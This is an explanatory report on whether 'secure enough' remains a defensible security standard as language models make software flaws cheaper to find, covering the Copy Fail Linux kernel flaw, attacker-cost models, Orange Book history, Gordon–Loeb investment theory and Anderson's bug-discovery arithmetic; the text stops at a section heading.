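# Can "secure enough" still be defended when software flaws are cheap to find?

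## What "secure enough" means and what it depends on

In computer security, a system with flaws still counts as secure enough when an attack would cost more than the attacker would gain, or when the remaining risk is worth accepting. Engineers settled on this standard because they could not build complex systems without flaws, a limit that the cryptographer Adi Shamir put first among his laws of security. The standard also relied on most attackers being unable to afford the search for flaws, because finding a usable one in a carefully maintained program took scarce experts a long time. Since 2024, language models have done a growing share of that search and made it cheaper, both for attackers and for the people who fix the flaws.

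### One flaw from discovery to repair

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a fault that lets someone make software do what its owner forbids. On 23 March 2026, Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, reported one to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. Lee found it partly with Theori's AI-assisted scanner, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026). The discovery cost is what it takes to find and confirm one real flaw like this, excluding what it takes to attack with the flaw or repair it.

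An attacker has to turn the flaw into an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that produces access or damage. The exploit for Copy Fail was a 732-byte Python script, and Techzine (2026) gives its estimated success rate as 100 per cent. It turned an ordinary user account into root, the account that controls the whole machine, but an outsider would still have needed to get into an ordinary account first. Engineers rely on such obstacles and deliberately build overlapping protections so that one flaw doesn't give an attacker everything. They call this defence in depth. They also try to shrink the attack surface, meaning all the parts of a system that an attacker can reach and try to misuse. Administrators who could not yet install a fix for Copy Fail could do this by blocking access to the faulty component (Help Net Security, *Nine-year-old Linux kernel flaw enables reliable local privilege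 escalation (CVE-2026-31431)*, 2026).

The kernel developers committed their fix on 1 April, nine days after the report. But most people get Linux from a distribution such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which has to package the fix before anyone can install it. When the flaw became public on 29 April, some major distributions had not shipped updates. A working exploit was online within 24 hours, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 1 May, according to Centripetal's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026). The researchers said the distributions knew in advance, Help Net Security reports, but Techzine says that nobody told the mailing list that normally carries such warnings. Either way, the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on the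 systems that need it, was at least four weeks for some machines.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use, or could use, before its vendor has a fix available. The Google Threat Intelligence Group counts only flaws that attackers exploited before a public patch existed. It tracked 90 of them in 2025, up from 78 in 2024, as The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports. Going by the published dates, Copy Fail does not meet Google's definition, because the fix came out before the known attacks, though some administrators still had to wait for their distribution to package it.

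Two rates matter once many people are searching for flaws. The rediscovery rate is the chance that a flaw one party finds will be found independently by another within a given time. If it is high, fixing a flaw probably takes it away from an attacker too. If it is low, attackers keep private stocks of flaws that defenders don't find. The repair rate is the share of known flaws for which vendors release a fix and users install it within a given time. Software has never reached zero flaws, but repair and hardening have kept serious attacks expensive enough to limit them, and this report calls that state the balance.

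In *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, Böhme (2025) gives two reasons why nobody can guarantee that repairs will eventually remove every flaw. First, nobody knows in advance every property that a secure system must have. For example, chip designers made processors faster by letting them guess which instructions would come next, and researchers saw only later that the timing of those guesses could leak secrets. Second, a proof of security applies to a model of the system. Even a program with a perfect proof can leak data if it runs on a faulty processor, and in 2023 one family of AMD chips turned out to leak data across virtual machines. Böhme concludes that security is a matter of degree and that the attacker's cost is a sensible way to measure it.

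### The cost inequality

Alex Gaynor, a software security engineer, gave the plainest statement of this view in 2018. His target was the saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. Since no sizeable system is free of vulnerabilities, the saying implies that no system is secure and that defence is hopeless. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, answers that "defenders win when they make compromising a system more expensive than it is profitable". For a single target, that comes to:

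*D + X + O + pF > V*

Here *D* is the cost of discovery, *X* the cost of building the exploit and *O* the cost of running the attack. The attacker's chance of being caught is *p*, and *F* is the penalty expressed in money. *V* is the target's value to the attacker, which can be very different from its value to the owner. For example, a company's files may be worth nothing to a thief unless he encrypts them and sells the key back to the company.

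Most of what security teams do affects terms other than *D*. Sandboxing confines a program so that breaking into it yields little. The attacker then has to find a second flaw and chain it to the first, which raises *X* as well as *D*. Storing passwords in scrambled form lowers *V*. Monitoring raises *p* and also *O*, because an intruder needs more time and skill to avoid detection. Gaynor points out that none of these measures removes a vulnerability, so anyone who thinks the job is to have no vulnerabilities would have to call them worthless.

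The price of an exploit can stay high even when flaws are plentiful. In September 2025 Apple introduced a hardware-backed defence against the memory flaws that spyware firms rely on. *Memory Integrity Enforcement* reports that Apple's researchers tried to rebuild exploit chains from past attacks by swapping in new flaws, but could not get any of them working again. Apple was testing its own product, however, and outside researchers have since built an exploit that works on a Mac despite the defence, with help from an AI model (Tsai, *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*).

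The inequality has a defect, though. It compares the attacker's costs with the value of one target, and a thief who finds a flaw in a popular program can rob everyone who runs it. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out what an exploit is worth to someone who robs one victim after another. Let *s* be the chance that an attack succeeds, and *d* the chance that using the exploit reveals it to the defenders, who then patch the flaw everywhere. The value *E* of holding the exploit is the expected profit from the next theft plus, with probability 1 − *d*, the value of still holding it afterwards. With the running cost *O* added to their model, this gives:

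*E = (sV − O − pF) + (1 − d)E*, and so *E = (sV − O − pF) / d*

An attack does not pay when *D + X* is greater than *E*. If every attack succeeds and exposes the flaw (*s* and *d* both equal 1), this condition reduces to the single-target inequality. If defenders notice only one attack in ten, the exploit is worth ten times as much as it would be if they noticed every one. Doubling *d* halves the attacker's expected income, even if nobody catches him.

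Schechter and Smith assume here that the thief has an endless supply of equally attractive victims and that patches reach them. They separately consider a thief who automates the attack and hits everyone at once, before a patch can arrive. Detection then comes too late to protect the other victims, but each further target adds to the thief's risk of losing everything, and this added risk deters him. It is very small when all the targets run identical defences.

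All of this applies to attackers who want money. Terrorists and business competitors gain from the damage itself, as Schechter and Smith note, so *V* may be large for them even where there is nothing to steal. Gaynor also worries that an owner can calculate carefully but assume the wrong attacker, and so conclude that a weak system is fine. Defences planned for amateurs, for example, do not help against Russian military intelligence.

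### Three readings of the standard

People use "secure enough" for at least three different claims, and a system can satisfy one of them while failing another.

The inequality expresses the claim that attacks are unprofitable. In his talk *Computer Security in the Real World*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson compared this to ordinary life, where locks and police are good enough if burglary is unprofitable. The claim would also help explain a puzzle Herley raises in *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*: most users neglect basic precautions, yet most of them do not get hacked every day. The claim fails if the gain exceeds the cost for even one capable attacker. Browser makers have long conceded that such attackers exist. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in 2026, describes the industry's aim as making exploits so expensive that only actors with practically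 unlimited budgets can afford them, and so valuable that even those actors hesitate to use them up.

Böhme suggests that owners can judge whether attack pays by looking at bug bounties, the rewards that companies offer for reports of flaws. If a company offers a large sum and nobody claims it, finding a flaw costs at least that much. The inference is weak if few people were looking, and Böhme warns that a system nobody wants to break will seem secure whatever its defences.

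"Secure enough" can also mean that the owner accepts the residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, similarly defines *adequate security* as security commensurate with the risk and the magnitude of harm. Errata Security's *Thinking on the margin (Economics)* (2011) argues that the Internet is secure enough because it is worth far more with hackers on it than no Internet would be, and because credit card companies make a profit there after all their losses. Some card thieves clearly do make money from their attacks, so an owner can reasonably accept the risk even where deterrence has failed.

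Accepting a risk can't be defended when the expected loss grows beyond what the owner would knowingly bear, or when the owner never had a sound estimate of it. The second problem is common. Lampson (2004) observed that people judge from experience how little security they can get away with, and decide they need little because there has been little damage. *Usable security* (Lampson, 2009) adds that the factors in the calculation are usually unknown and that people seldom even try to estimate them. An owner who reasons from past losses will be wrong when attackers' costs have just dropped.

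Regulators and courts mostly ask whether the maker or operator took reasonable care. The US consumer regulator, the FTC (2014), says it does not require perfect security and that a breach alone does not prove a violation. It looks at how sensitive the data are, how large and complex the business is, and how much the available tools for reducing vulnerabilities cost. An appeals court described a similar cost-benefit test in a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, as Inside Privacy's *Third Circuit Upholds FTC's Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham* reports. To defeat a claim of reasonable care, one has to point to an affordable precaution that the company skipped and that would have prevented more harm than it cost. Such precautions are easier to identify when flaws are cheap to find, because a search that only a few firms could once afford starts to look like something any careful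 firm would do.

### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. A target is worth $50,000 to an attacker, and every attack succeeds. Running an attack costs $5,000, and the expected penalty is another $5,000 (a 2 per cent chance of losing $250,000). The cost of finding a flaw falls from $100,000 to $1,000.

| Case (invented figures) | Discovery | Exploit building | Operation and expected penalty | Total cost | Result of one attack |
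|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive discovery | $100,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $130,000 | Loses $80,000 |
| Cheap discovery | $1,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $31,000 | Gains $19,000 |
| Cheap discovery, hardened target | $1,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $71,000 | Loses $21,000 |

If building an exploit costs $20,000, the inequality flips when discovery costs less than $20,000, because the terms other than discovery add up to only $30,000. If the owner hardens the system so that a working exploit costs $60,000, those terms add up to $70,000, and the single attack would lose money even if discovery were free. So a fall in discovery cost can flip the inequality only for systems where the attack would be profitable if discovery were free.

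A thief who reuses an exploit pays for discovery and exploit building only once, and each further victim brings him $40,000 after running costs and risk. At the old discovery cost, he breaks even on the third victim of the unhardened system, so a shared flaw could be profitable even before AI. For the hardened system, the formula from Schechter and Smith implies that when discovery cost $100,000, defenders had to expose and patch the exploit after at least one attack in four to make it unprofitable. At $1,000, they have to do so after about two attacks in three.

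The same change affects which protections are worth buying for the owner. Suppose a break-in would cost her $200,000 and she estimates a 1 per cent chance of one each year. Her expected loss is $2,000 a year, so she reasonably declines a protection that costs $15,000. If cheaper attacks raise the chance to 10 per cent, her expected loss is $20,000 and the protection is worth buying, as long as it prevents most break-ins. The software's maker can run the same $1,000 search as the attacker, and if it doesn't, it will have trouble justifying that decision later.

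The maker's search could also raise the attacker's costs again, if it removes the flaws that are cheap to find and users install the fixes. Mozilla expects something like this. It argues that attackers profited from flaws that took months of expert work to uncover, and that this advantage shrinks once all discoveries are cheap. *The day after the zero-days* (2026), published on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, raises the opposite worry. It argues that the old model worked as long as human labour limited discovery, but that discovery now grows with spending on AI while the capacity to absorb patches does not. The disagreement is partly about how many flaws there are and how fast people can repair them. It also raises the question of whether cheap discovery refutes the "secure enough" standard or only changes the figures put into it.

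## How "secure enough" replaced the aim of perfect security, 1970s to 2014

"Secure enough" became the accepted aim only after a serious attempt at something stronger. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted computers on which a hostile user could not reach secret files at all. Its machines had begun to serve many people at once, some of whom were not cleared for everything on them. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Military Airlift Command, which ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but sometimes had to keep a mission secret. Since nobody trusted a computer to keep such users apart, the Air Force bought separate machines, ran secret work at night or cleared everyone to the highest level. The consultant James P. Anderson and a panel of experts estimated that these workarounds cost an extra $100 million a year.

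### The case against patching

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, rejected the idea of securing a system by letting friendly attackers break in and then patching the flaws they had exploited. Every such "tiger team" had succeeded by then. Repairing one large system this way had recently taken more than 250 changes to the operating system and 10 to 15 person-years, yet a second team then broke in with less than one person-week of work.

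Anderson also estimated what each approach would cost the owner and the attacker:

| What the owner does | Cost to the owner | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system as it is | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Repairs the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rebuilds parts of the system | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigns it from scratch | $10 million | "Blocked" |

In terms of the cost inequality, $500,000 of patching raised the attacker's cost by only $5,000. The dollar figures are guesses by a panel that was asking for an $8 million research programme, so the second break-in is better evidence than the table. But the panel's preference for the last row is understandable, because a foreign intelligence service would gladly pay $250,000 for American war plans. Roger Schell (1979), the Air Force officer who had commissioned the study, added in *Computer Security* that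 the military cannot sue the KGB, whereas a company can at least take a thief to court. With *V* that large and *pF* close to zero, partial security would not deter such an attacker.

Schell called the routine of breaking in and repairing the "penetrate and patch treadmill". In his experience, new testers found new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. Repairs were also likely to contain mistakes, because the repairers faced the same hard design problem that had produced the original flaws. Honeywell corrected every flaw that his team had reported in Multics, an operating system with an unusually good security design, but the team got in again through a flaw that the corrections had introduced. Schell concluded that the designer had to find all the holes while the enemy needed only one. Gaynor attacked that saying four decades later, but Schell, who did not think defence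 was hopeless, had used it to argue for a different kind of system.

Anderson proposed relying on one small mechanism, the reference monitor, instead of the whole operating system. It would check every request by a program to read a file, run another program or use a device against a list of permissions. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough for people to test and analyse completely. Honeywell's GCOS operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to meet the last condition.

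The software part of this mechanism became known as the security kernel. If designers proved that the kernel enforced the rules, flaws anywhere else in the software could not expose secrets. So even this programme promised only that a small core would be free of flaws. Schell wrote that the kernel's design was penetration-proof, even against attacks its designers had never thought of. Böhme's objection applies here, because the proof covers a model of the system and the machine may behave differently.

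### The Orange Book and its missing customers

The Air Force never fully funded its kernel project, which collapsed in 1976. The idea survived in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or Orange Book, which the Defense Department published in 1983. By then the department had given up on commissioning secure systems itself and hoped that vendors would build them if it graded their products. The grades rose from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system let users decide who could read their files and recorded security events. From B1 up, the system also had to enforce secrecy labels that ordinary users could not override. For A1, developers had to use an approved proof tool to help show that the system's specification agreed with a mathematical model of security.

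Even A1 did not require a proof that the program matched its specification. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes the dispute this caused. Robert Boyer and J Moore, specialists in automated proof, called this omission a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that a vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone had proved a whole system, and that proofs about the design were a good way to find mistakes. The labour figures support Neumann. On one early project, trained specialists verified two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such people. At that rate, the 10,000-line kernel of SCOMP, the Honeywell machine that earned the first A1 rating, would have taken one specialist 1,700 to 5,000 working days.

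Few customers wanted the result. Lipner lists 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, counting repeat evaluations of new versions. Only four were at A1, while 60 were at C2 or B1. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP machines and never broke even on them. Its marketing staff said an A1 rating would bring in at most 5 per cent more business than a B3 rating.

Digital Equipment Corporation conceived a secure kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and began full field tests only in late 1989. By then the hardware was old, the kernel did not support Ethernet, and customers were moving from shared machines to workstations. Export controls also threatened sales, even to NATO allies. Digital cancelled the product in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that sales would never have covered the cost of fixing these problems. Some of his colleagues thought there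 were enough buyers.

Both cases resulted from a vicious circle. Evaluation could take years, so a highly secure product was expensive and already out of date when it went on sale. Buyers chose something newer and cheaper, and the low sales kept the secure product's price high. Government agencies did the same, putting strict security requirements into their requests for proposals and later waiving them. The labels were also awkward to use. In a Navy experiment, a message system built on the standard secrecy model proved almost unusable. The National Academies noted around 1990 that vendors who wanted a respectable grade often adapted an existing product to reach B1. Anderson had said that this kind of retrofitting would not work.

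Customers' choices show only what very strong security was worth to them, so they don't prove that it costs more than it is worth overall. In *Economics*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, Ross Anderson (2020) argues that many security failures come from wrong incentives, because the people who guard a system are often not the ones who suffer when it fails. He opens the chapter with a remark by the security engineer Earl Boebert, who saw a growing need for high-assurance software and was sure that "market forces are never going to provide it".

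The lower grades did not add much protection either. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial products, and Lipner reports that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. Nearly all of the evaluated products had modest grades, so this is little evidence of what A1 could have done. In 2014 the US evaluation body stated that broad evaluations of operating systems no longer brought enough security to justify their cost. By then it was using the Common Criteria, the international successor to the Orange Book. The Common Criteria scores products partly by how much effort an attack takes.

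### Shamir's laws and Lampson's locks

Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, wrote the best-known statement of the more modest view. His three laws of security are that absolutely secure systems do not exist, that to halve your vulnerability you have to double your expenditure, and that attackers typically bypass cryptography instead of breaking it.

Sources date Shamir's three laws anywhere from the 1980s to 2003. This wording comes from a slide in his Turing Award lecture, which Financial Cryptography's *Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir* (2004) reproduces. The award was for 2002, but he gave the lecture in June 2003, according to Kabay's *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography* (2004). ISRAEL21c traces an older list, his ten commandments of commercial security, to a 1995 lecture. The first commandment already warns against aiming for perfect security and says to roughly double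 spending to halve risk.

The 1980s date comes from Threatpost's *‘Fully Secure Systems Don’t Exist’*, a report on a conference talk in which Shamir looked back thirty years. The report mentions the Snowden documents, so it dates from 2013 at the earliest, which would put the laws in the mid-1980s or a little later. But it cites no text from that time, so it is safest to date the first two ideas to 1995 at the latest, and the three laws in the form people quote to June 2003.

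The second law explains why an owner should stop before reaching perfect security. Suppose, with invented figures, that $100,000 of protection leaves an expected loss of $400,000. Spending another $100,000 halves that loss, saving $200,000. The next halving costs a further $200,000 but saves only $100,000. Shamir said "roughly" in 1995, which suggests he meant a rule of thumb. The exact ratio matters less than the fact that each improvement costs more and achieves less. He accepted very weak protection where little was at stake. Kabay reports that his examples were postage stamps and newspaper vending machines, which give anyone with a coin access to the whole pile.

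Lampson made a similar argument in 2004, when he compared computer security with locks and police. He argued that practical security balances the cost of protection against the risk of loss, which is the cost of recovering from a loss times its probability. When protection costs more than the risk of loss, a sensible owner accepts the losses as a cost of doing business. Protection is also a nuisance to run, which adds to its cost. The comparison with police is the weakest part of the argument because, as Lampson recognised, somebody on the Internet can attack from anywhere.

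### How much to spend: the Gordon–Loeb model

Shamir and Lampson did not say how much protection is enough. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors, worked out an answer in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Their firm chooses the amount *z* to spend on protecting a set of information, and it wants to maximise

*[v − S(z,v)]L − z*

Here *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and *S(z,v)* is that probability if it spends an extra *z*. *L* is the monetary loss from a breach times the chance that somebody attempts one. The first term is therefore the expected loss that the spending prevents, and the firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss.

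Take *S = v/(az + 1)*, where *a* measures how productive the spending is. The last dollar prevents a dollar of loss when *avL/(az + 1)² = 1*, so the best spend is

*z\* = (√(avL) − 1)/a*

With *a* = 0.00001 and *L* = $1 million, *aL* is 10. If *v* is 0.5, the firm should spend about $124,000 and accept a breach probability of about 22 per cent. If *v* is 0.9, it should spend $200,000 and accept 30 per cent. So a firm that becomes more vulnerable should spend more and still accept more risk. If *v* is 0.1 or less, it should spend nothing.

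One way to represent cheaper flaw discovery is to raise *v*, say from 0.5 to 0.9. If the tools that find flaws also make the firm's own spending twice as productive, the best spend is about $162,000 and the accepted probability of a breach is 21 per cent, slightly lower than at the start. If spending becomes half as productive instead, because new flaws appear faster than the firm can deal with them, the best spend is about $224,000 and the accepted probability is 42 per cent. The model has no point at which "secure enough" stops making sense, although an owner might well refuse to run a system with a 42 per cent chance of a breach.

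The best-known result is that the firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, about 37 per cent, of the expected loss *vL*. In the example it spends about 25 per cent at the lower vulnerability and 22 per cent at the higher one. Gordon and Loeb proved the bound for two classes of functions, but it does not hold for every *S* that meets their general assumptions. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a counterexample in which optimal spending reaches 50 per cent. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the bound holds as long as no extra dollar cuts the breach probability by a larger percentage than the dollar before it. A protection that does almost nothing until the firm has paid for all of it can violate that condition.

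The bound also relies on the firm caring only about averages, which is why Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses. *L* counts only the firm's own losses, which is a version of Ross Anderson's complaint. If a breach in the example also cost customers $1 million, the best spending level for the firm and its customers combined would be about $216,000 at *v* = 0.5, but the firm would still choose $124,000.

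Gordon and Loeb's second class of functions, *S = v^(az + 1)*, gives stranger advice. The same values of *a* and *L* produce these results:

| Function | Vulnerability *v* | Best spend | Accepted breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v/(az + 1)* | 0.5 | $124,000 | 22% |
| *v/(az + 1)* | 0.9 | $200,000 | 30% |
| *v^(az + 1)* | 0.5 | $179,000 | 14% |
| *v^(az + 1)* | 0.9 | $0 | 90% |

With this function, the first $100,000 squares the breach probability. That lowers a probability of 0.5 to 0.25, preventing $250,000 of expected loss, but it lowers 0.9 only to 0.81, preventing $90,000, and further spending does not make up the difference. The function describes assets so exposed that any protection the firm can afford barely helps, so the firm does best to spend its money elsewhere. Anderson's estimates for patching in 1972 were similar. The two functions lead to opposite decisions about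 a very vulnerable system, so an owner has to know how quickly spending reduces the danger, and few owners do.

### Why weak systems survived

A firm may have good reasons to accept a 22 per cent chance that an attack succeeds, but those reasons do not stop anyone from attacking. That leaves Herley's puzzle of why most careless users come to no harm. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, offered an explanation in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). A thief who attacks a million people at once cannot study each of them and pick the weakest point. In simplified form, his attack pays only if

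*average success rate × average gain > cost per target*

One of their examples is the bank customer whose password is the name of her dog. Anyone can find out one dog's name, but finding out a million costs more than the information is worth. Suppose that one customer in 1,000 has such a password and $500 to steal. A thief who researches every customer then gains an average of 50 cents from each. If the research costs $1 per customer, he loses money, and the careless customer stays safe because he cannot tell in advance which of the 1,000 she is.

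The argument applies only to attackers who want to profit from large numbers of people, not to those who target a personal enemy or someone conspicuously rich. It is also weak when every target runs the same flawed program, because the success rate is then high and each further target costs almost nothing. And it depends on the cost of researching each target. If a machine could find out the dogs' names for 10 cents each, the same attack would make money even if no one's password got weaker.

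### An attacker who reacts

The Gordon–Loeb model treats the probability of attack as fixed, like the chance of a flood, and assumes attackers don't respond to what the firm does. Schell had already objected in 1979 that using a single figure for the probability of a threat can mean treating a planned operation as a random incident. In *A Brief Introduction to Information Security*, Böhme and Moore (2013) argue that engineers can often work out how safe a bridge is from average failure rates, but an intelligent attacker can anticipate any simple probabilistic rule and change his plans. With limited resources, he will go for the weakest part. If a firm protects its web server, he may therefore turn to its payroll system, and the spending would then have prevented much less loss than *S* implied.

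In principle, *S* can already include the attacker's response, but someone still has to estimate that response. In *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, Huseyin Cavusoglu and colleagues (2008) compared firms that take the attacker's effort as given with firms that use game theory to anticipate it. Firms that took the effort as given generally did worse, unless their estimate of it was close to the truth. The gap shrank over time if they kept revising the estimate from experience. So the simple model is tolerable when attackers change slowly enough for firms to learn.

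Böhme and Moore's earlier model, *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), also included an attacker who reacts to the defender. The defender faces a list of possible ways in and knows only roughly what each would cost an attacker. In every round the attacker uses the cheapest one still open, if the attack is profitable, and the defender can then close it. A defender who knows well which ways in are cheapest should close those in advance. As her uncertainty grows, more of her advance spending goes on routes that nobody would have used, and it becomes better to wait and close whatever the attacker exploits. Leaving known kinds of weakness open can therefore be rational even when good defences are for sale.

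This treats something close to Schell's treadmill as a respectable policy. It works only if the defender notices each attack, survives the loss and closes the hole before the next round, and if late repairs don't cost much more than early ones. The attacker's next way in must also cost more than the last. This always holds in the model, because the list of ways in is finite and closing one never opens another. On Multics, however, Schell's team had seen closing one hole open another.

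## Whether the supply of flaws runs out: the arguments of 1999 to 2017

In Böhme and Moore's model, every repair leaves the attacker fewer ways in, but real software may contain so many flaws that the repaired ones are a negligible share. Repairs would then barely raise the attacker's discovery cost, and defenders would have to rely on the other terms of the cost inequality. From the late 1990s, researchers tried to work out which case was closer to the truth, first with probability models and later with records of old flaws.

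### Paddy and Brian

In 2001 Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagined a large product such as Windows 2000 with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An imagined attacker, Paddy, works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

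If each of a million bugs takes an average of a billion hours to find, one is found about every thousand hours, so Paddy finds about one bug in his first year. Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 in the same year and have a 10 per cent chance of having found Paddy's. But at one bug per thousand hours, Brian's ten million hours yield about 10,000 bugs. That is 1 per cent of the total, so his chance of having found Paddy's bug is also about 1 per cent. The printed figures would be roughly right if Brian had 100 million hours, so Anderson may have left out a zero.

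Anderson's conclusion still holds, and the corrected figures strengthen it. Brian tests 10,000 times as much as Paddy and still misses Paddy's bug 99 times out of 100, because he cannot know which of the million bugs Paddy will find. Anderson expected Brian to find it after ten years, but at 1 per cent a year he would need about a hundred years on average. Anderson later restated the example with consistent figures in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. There, the attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find an attack, and a defender who spends a million hours has very little chance of finding the same bug first.

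Anderson considered three ways around this problem. One was that perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need 100 volunteers, or a grey market where he could swap information with other groups. That makes his year's work harder, but it doesn't improve Brian's chance of having found the flaw that Paddy's group finds.

A single fix might also remove many flaws. Anderson gave the example of stack overflows, in which a program writes more data than it has room for and so overwrites the memory that controls what it does next. If half of the security flaws were stack overflows, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program the computer can run) might remove all of those.

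The remaining option was to make the security-critical part of the system so small that people could find every bug in it, as the designers of security kernels had tried to do in the 1970s. Anderson did not expect vendors to do this soon, because it would make applications harder to write, and a vendor wins its market by attracting application developers.

### Cheaper discovery for both sides

Anderson did not ask what would happen if searching became cheaper for Paddy and Brian alike. What follows is this report's own arithmetic, using his inputs. Suppose that an hour of testing becomes *k* times as productive for both of them. Paddy then finds about *k* flaws in a year. Brian misses any particular flaw with probability exp(−0.01*k*), so the number that Paddy holds and Brian has not found is about

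*k · exp(−0.01k)*

At *k* = 1 this is one flaw. It rises to 37 at *k* = 100, the worst point for Brian, then falls to about 3 at *k* = 500 and to less than 0.1 at *k* = 1,000. Discovery has to become about 650 times cheaper before Brian is back to one flaw. Those who think cheap discovery helps attackers and those who think it helps defenders could therefore both be right, about different parts of the curve.

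The formula treats a flaw as harmless once Brian knows about it, but he also has to get it repaired. Suppose that the vendor fixes, and users install, a share *f* of what Brian finds. The number of flaws that Paddy can still use is then

*k[1 − f(1 − exp(−0.01k))]*

| Discovery is cheaper by a factor of | Paddy's usable flaws if *f* = 100% | If *f* = 90% | If *f* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
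| 100 | 37 | 43 | 68 |
| 500 | 3 | 53 | 252 |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1 | 100 | 500 |

The good outcome depends on complete repair. If the vendor and its users repair only a share *f* of Brian's finds, Paddy keeps at least 1 − *f* of everything he finds, so his stock eventually grows in proportion to *k*. At *k* = 1,000, they would have to repair 99.9 per cent of Brian's finds to leave Paddy with a single flaw.

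Even assuming that *f* stays constant is generous to Brian, because at *k* = 1,000 he finds nearly all of the million flaws within the year. Anderson joked that Brian would send so many reports that Microsoft would filter out his mail. If the vendor could repair only 10,000 flaws a year, the number Brian originally found, *f* would drop to 1 per cent and Paddy would keep about 990 of his flaws.

A year-end count of flaws also doesn't show what happens during the year. With steady searching, making discovery ten times cheaper has the same effect on the count as searching for ten times as long. So at *k* = 1,000, Paddy's stock still reaches the peak of 37 about five weeks into the year, even if Brian repairs everything at once. A spy who needs one flaw for one afternoon could use one then.

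All this assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find, that Paddy and Brian search independently, and that nobody adds new code. If they use similar tools and look in similar places, they will find the same flaws more often, which helps Brian. New code helps Paddy because it adds new flaws. Dropping the assumption of equal difficulty changes the result more than either of these.

### When the remaining flaws are harder to find

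Testers find the obvious flaws first. In 1999 Anderson and two colleagues worked out what this does to a large program, and his paper on open and closed systems builds on their result. Give each flaw its own rate of discovery. After a long period of testing, *t*, the flaws with high rates are gone, and those with very low rates hardly ever turn up. What a tester finds next mostly comes from the flaws in between. Under fairly general conditions, the rate at which more testing reveals flaws is then about

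*K/t*

where *K* depends on how good the code was at the start. After ten years of testing, flaws turn up at a tenth of the rate that testers saw after one year. The rate keeps falling but does not reach zero within any realistic amount of testing. This agrees with what safety engineers already knew, which is that a complex system has to go through at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures.

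Anderson used the formula to argue that, in an ideal world, publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally. Suppose that keeping the code closed makes flaws λ times harder to find. The attacker's search slows down by that factor, but so did all the earlier testing, so testers have left behind flaws that are easier to find. The two effects cancel:

*K / (λ · t/λ) = K/t*

By the same reasoning, a tool that makes flaws *k* times easier for everyone to find should make no difference in the long run.

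The long run can take years to arrive, though. Suppose (again this report's own arithmetic) that testers have worked on a program for ten years when a tool arrives that makes searching 100 times as productive. An attacker with the tool at first finds flaws 100 times as fast as before, because the testers did all their earlier work without it. If the testers then use the tool for the same number of hours a year as they worked before, the attacker still finds flaws about nine times as fast after one year and returns to his old rate after about ten. The testers could bring him back to that rate in one year by working ten times as many hours.

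In the model where all flaws are equally hard to find, defenders who search enough can eliminate them all. But if difficulty varies as Anderson assumed, extra searching at best restores the earlier balance, and there are always more flaws that are harder to find.

Anderson doubted that real systems would meet the conditions of his theorem. He expected the exceptions to matter most, and several of them concern repair. According to a study he cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. Most network attacks at the time used flaws that vendors had already patched. He also suggested that new code might add flaws about as fast as testers removed old ones, so a program could stay equally unreliable for years despite diligent repair.

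Attackers' motives can change suddenly as well. In the early 1990s Sky TV began to encrypt the channel that carried *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption. Anderson gives a worse example from banking. For some 20 years, few flaws were known in the special processors that protect cash machine PINs, because almost nobody outside the payment industry looked for them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000 and soon found many more, which left the technology largely ineffective.

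### Sparse or dense

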